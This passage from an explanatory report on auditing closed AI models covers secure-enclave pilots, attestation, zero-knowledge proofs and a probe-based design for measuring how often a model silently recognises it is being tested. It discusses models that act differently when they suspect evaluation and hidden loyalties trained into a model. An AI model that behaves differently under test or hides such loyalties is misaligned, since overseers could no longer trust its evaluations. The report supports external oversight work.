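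Encryption would be little help if the software inside the enclave sent the tests to the developer. In a process called *attestation*, the chip therefore calculates and signs a *hash* of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. The evaluator can build the same software from its public source code, calculate the expected hash and compare the two. A certificate from the manufacturer confirms that the signature came from a genuine chip. The evaluator also includes a fresh random number in each request, which stops the operator from replaying an old report. The evaluator sends its tests over an encrypted connection only after these checks.

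Both sides may also want to hide parts of their code. Trask and colleagues would let each side black out sections, provided the enclave checks that those sections call only approved functions. For example, hidden code could multiply and add numbers but could not open a network connection. The evaluator would not learn how the developer arranged the calculations, but would know that the hidden code could not send the tests elsewhere.

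The evaluator still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that it will not collude with whoever runs the machine. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, warns that current enclaves offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. This matters more if the developer owns the data centre, because its staff could physically access the chips.

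### What the enclave pilots tested

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot by the non-profit OpenMined with staff from Anthropic and what was then the UK AI Safety Institute. In place of its private models, Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an open-weight model from 2019 whose largest version has only 1.5 billion weights. The institute used five rows of a public biology dataset in place of secret tests. Anthropic and the institute approved the code together and ran it in an enclave on an Nvidia H100 accelerator.

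The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call, but moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and carry it out, but neither was protecting a real secret. The researcher could see the model's architecture, and the pilot used a single accelerator. Trask and colleagues warned that in a larger cluster, the timing of messages between chips could reveal information about the model.

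Google tried the method with secret model weights and prompts in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with AVERI, OpenMined, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and MLCommons, which produces AI benchmarks. AVERI used MLCommons prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's institute used its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and the setup was meant to stop Google from seeing the prompts or answers.

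The protection for the evaluators was weaker than the design allows. Google did not have time to rewrite all of its software with open-source components, so AVERI accepted some code it could not inspect. The enclave ran on Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation report, so Google was the developer, the cloud provider and part of the checking system. The general argument for enclaves depends on more separation between these roles. The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model well behind Google's current Gemini 4. The evaluators received only the model's answers, so the pilot protected black-box tests but gave no one deeper access.

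A third experiment gave internal access, but to an open-weight model. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the Brussels think tank Pour Demain used vLLM-Lens to capture activations from GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, inside an enclave of eight H200 accelerators. Pour Demain's design also covers steering, input gradients, and analysis of which parts of the network handle each token. McCann-Sayles and Verma's company, Tinfoil, supplied the enclave and would benefit from wider use of such enclaves.

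The enclave slowed the interpretability work by 33% to 38%, compared with about 5% to 7% for ordinary use of a model. Normally, the software records the hundreds of instructions needed to generate a token and replays them with a single command. The recording skips the code that copies out activations, so vLLM-Lens has to send the instructions one by one. Each instruction then crosses the slow part of the enclave, an encrypted link between the main processor and the accelerator.

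The interpretability tool, vLLM-Lens, caused more delay than the enclave did. In one set of timings, a task took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with vLLM-Lens, and 2.168 seconds with vLLM-Lens in the enclave, which is almost five times as long as normal. McCann-Sayles and Verma think developers could reduce the delay by using the slow method only for the layers under study.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that enclaves for evaluation would become feasible in one to four years. For models that fit on a single server, the experiments of 2026 support the early end of that range. But *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that current enclaves are generally unsuitable for running the most powerful models at scale, because the models' weights take up several terabytes. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* considers the enclave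 hardware ready for use, but says that developers still need to build and test a standard interface for reading internals.

Enclaves also suit planned tests better than exploration. Both sides must approve the code before it runs, but an interpretability researcher may want to write a new experiment after every result. *INTCC* (2026) describes this conflict and proposes a system that would allow interactive work while checking that each step follows agreed rules. Until something like it works on large models, an evaluator who doesn't know what to look for would probably learn more on the developer's premises.

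### What a zero-knowledge proof can establish

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. A developer could use one to prove that a particular answer came from a particular set of weights while keeping the weights secret. The evaluator would not need to trust a chip manufacturer.

A model with one weight, w, illustrates how a public number can tie a developer to a secret weight. Suppose w is 3, and the developer publishes 2^w, which is 8. The developer later says that the input 3 produced the output 9. Anyone can check this by confirming that 8^3 and 2^9 both equal 512. If the developer had secretly switched to w = 4, the output would have been 12, and the check would have failed because 2^12 is 4,096. Real systems use a kind of arithmetic that makes it impractical to work out w from the published number. They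 also have to cover billions of steps, some of which are not multiplications, and they add random numbers to hide the intermediate values.

In this example, the checker could find w by dividing 9 by 3. Real proofs also conceal only what the answers don't already reveal. The developer sees the tests too, because it needs the inputs to run the model and produce the proof. An evaluator who wants to hide the tests would need an enclave or another method.

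The main obstacle is the time it takes to produce a proof. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that this has historically been many orders of magnitude slower than running the model. Researchers have narrowed the gap over the past two years, and the summary describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years. If a proof took 1,000 times as long as a one-second answer, proving 10,000 answers one after another would take about 116 days.

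An auditor could reduce the time needed by checking a sample. The developer would first commit to all 10,000 answers, and the auditor would then choose 100 at random and ask for proofs, which would take about 28 hours. If the developer had faked 5% of the answers, the chance of catching at least one fake would be 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. Sampling would be less likely to catch a developer that had faked only a few crucial answers.

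Proofs could also cover other calculations, such as a probe's score or the amount of computing power used in training. A proof would show that the developer calculated the probe's score correctly, but not that the probe detects deception.

### Testing for silent awareness without exporting activations

Suppose an auditor wants to measure how often a closed model recognises a test without mentioning it. The developer agrees to run the test in an enclave and release only summary scores. The method resembles the one Anthropic used on Mythos Preview.

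1. The auditor writes pairs of prompts that differ in whether the situation is a test, along with a separate set of test scenarios. The auditor develops the analysis code on an open-weight model.
2. The developer reads the code, but not the prompts, and confirms that it will return only an agreed list of numbers.
3. Inside the enclave, the code trains a probe on half of the pairs and measures its errors on the other half. It then applies the probe to the test scenarios. Another language model in the enclave removes any turns in which the target mentions being tested.
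4. The enclave returns the counts and error rates, then deletes everything else.

On the second half of the pairs, the probe detects 80% of the recognised tests and wrongly flags 5% of the other prompts. It then flags 988 of 10,000 turns in which the model never mentioned a test. If A is the true number of turns with silent awareness, the expected number of flags is 0.8A + 0.05(10,000 − A). Setting this equal to 988 gives A ≈ 651, or 6.5% of turns. Without the correction, the auditor would have reported 9.9%.

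The estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. The test scenarios may contain more suspicious requests than the training pairs, and the probe may flag suspicion as test awareness. If it wrongly flags 8% of ordinary turns in these scenarios instead of 5%, the estimate falls to 2.6%. The auditor can't tell from the summary scores which rate applies, but could ask for 50 flagged and 50 unflagged transcripts, which contain only what an ordinary query would have returned.

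The auditor also needs to know whether awareness affects behaviour. The code could run 2,000 scenarios normally, again with the awareness direction suppressed, and a third time with an unrelated direction suppressed as a control. Suppose the model misbehaves in 40 normal runs, 70 runs with the awareness direction suppressed and 44 control runs. Suppressing awareness would then have raised the rate from 2% to 3.5%, with a 95% confidence interval for the increase of about 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points. The small change in the control runs suggests that most of the increase did not come from simply interfering with the model. But as with Mythos Preview, the direction might represent suspicion of the user as well as awareness of a test.

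This design would let an outside auditor repeat the most important parts of a developer's analysis without receiving any activations. The auditor would have trouble discovering that the probe had learned the wrong concept, because they could not freely examine the activations when a result looked odd. They could submit a second analysis, but the developer would have to approve it.

### Whether customers use the model that the auditor tested

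An enclave can include the weight file in its signed hash, so the auditor can record which file it tested. This record doesn't prove that customers receive answers from the same file.

To close this gap, the developer could sign its public answers to tie each one to a particular set of weights. *AViD Workshop 2026* says that current methods could prove which version is running, and that Anthropic has committed to developing a prototype. The same check could also help companies detect insider tampering with the model that customers use. It would not detect a hidden loyalty trained into the approved version.

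Another option is to rerun a sample of public answers with the tested weights and compare the results. This is difficult because accelerators may add the same numbers in different orders, and the resulting tiny rounding differences can change a word. Researchers have built a prototype that handles this. A third option is hardware that would verify both the tests and the model, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes. Such hardware could also prove that a developer had run certain tests at regular intervals during training.

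Even if the weights match, customers may get different behaviour because the developer has added filters or hidden instructions. An auditor who wants to describe the product has to verify those too. The European Commission could do this by demanding access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, but a private auditor would need the developer's permission.

### Cost, staff time, leaks and control

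Computing costs are a weak reason to refuse a planned test. At $2.50 an hour for each accelerator, an eight-accelerator server costs $6,720 for two weeks. If an enclave makes the work take 38% longer, the cost rises to about $9,300. A model that needed 20 such servers would cost about $185,000, less than half of the $400,000 worth of tokens that METR estimated it used to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Building the system would cost more, but the developer could use it for many audits.

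Staff time is a more serious problem. If every analysis took as long to approve as the one in OpenMined's 2024 pilot, 200 analyses would require about 94 hours of joint calls. In the 2026 report, Trask and colleagues still describe legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. Developers could save time by giving one-time approval to standard operations, such as training a probe on one layer or suppressing a listed direction. Charnock and colleagues also recommend common standards for evaluations, which would leave less to negotiate each time.

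Summary scores could leak secrets, but they are a very slow way to steal weights. A count between 0 and 10,000 carries about 13 bits of information, so a run that returns a dozen counts reveals about 20 bytes. A thief would need 12.5 billion such runs to copy the 250 GB compressed model from the earlier example. A single run could still reveal a small secret, such as the number of activations in a layer, if the evaluator's code disguised it as a test score. Reviewing the code and limiting the number of runs would reduce this risk. A legitimate result could still embarrass the company, but it should not be treated as a security leak.

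The developer's control over the interface is a harder problem. Shevlane acknowledges the criticism that structured access concentrates power in AI companies, and replies that other organisations or governments could make the decisions about access. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* suggests giving researchers special logins and letting a neutral third party decide which uses to allow. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends that policymakers create an independently mediated access programme for researchers.

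A neutral body could stop a company from excluding its critics, but researchers would gain little if the company still chose which functions the interface offered. The body, or a law, would also have to require a minimum set of functions, and Apollo's list is one candidate. Enclaves shift some control to the evaluator, because both sides must approve the code and the party that sets up the enclave has no extra power except to switch it off. However, a developer can still refuse to approve a test it dislikes, unless a contract or a regulator requires it to agree.
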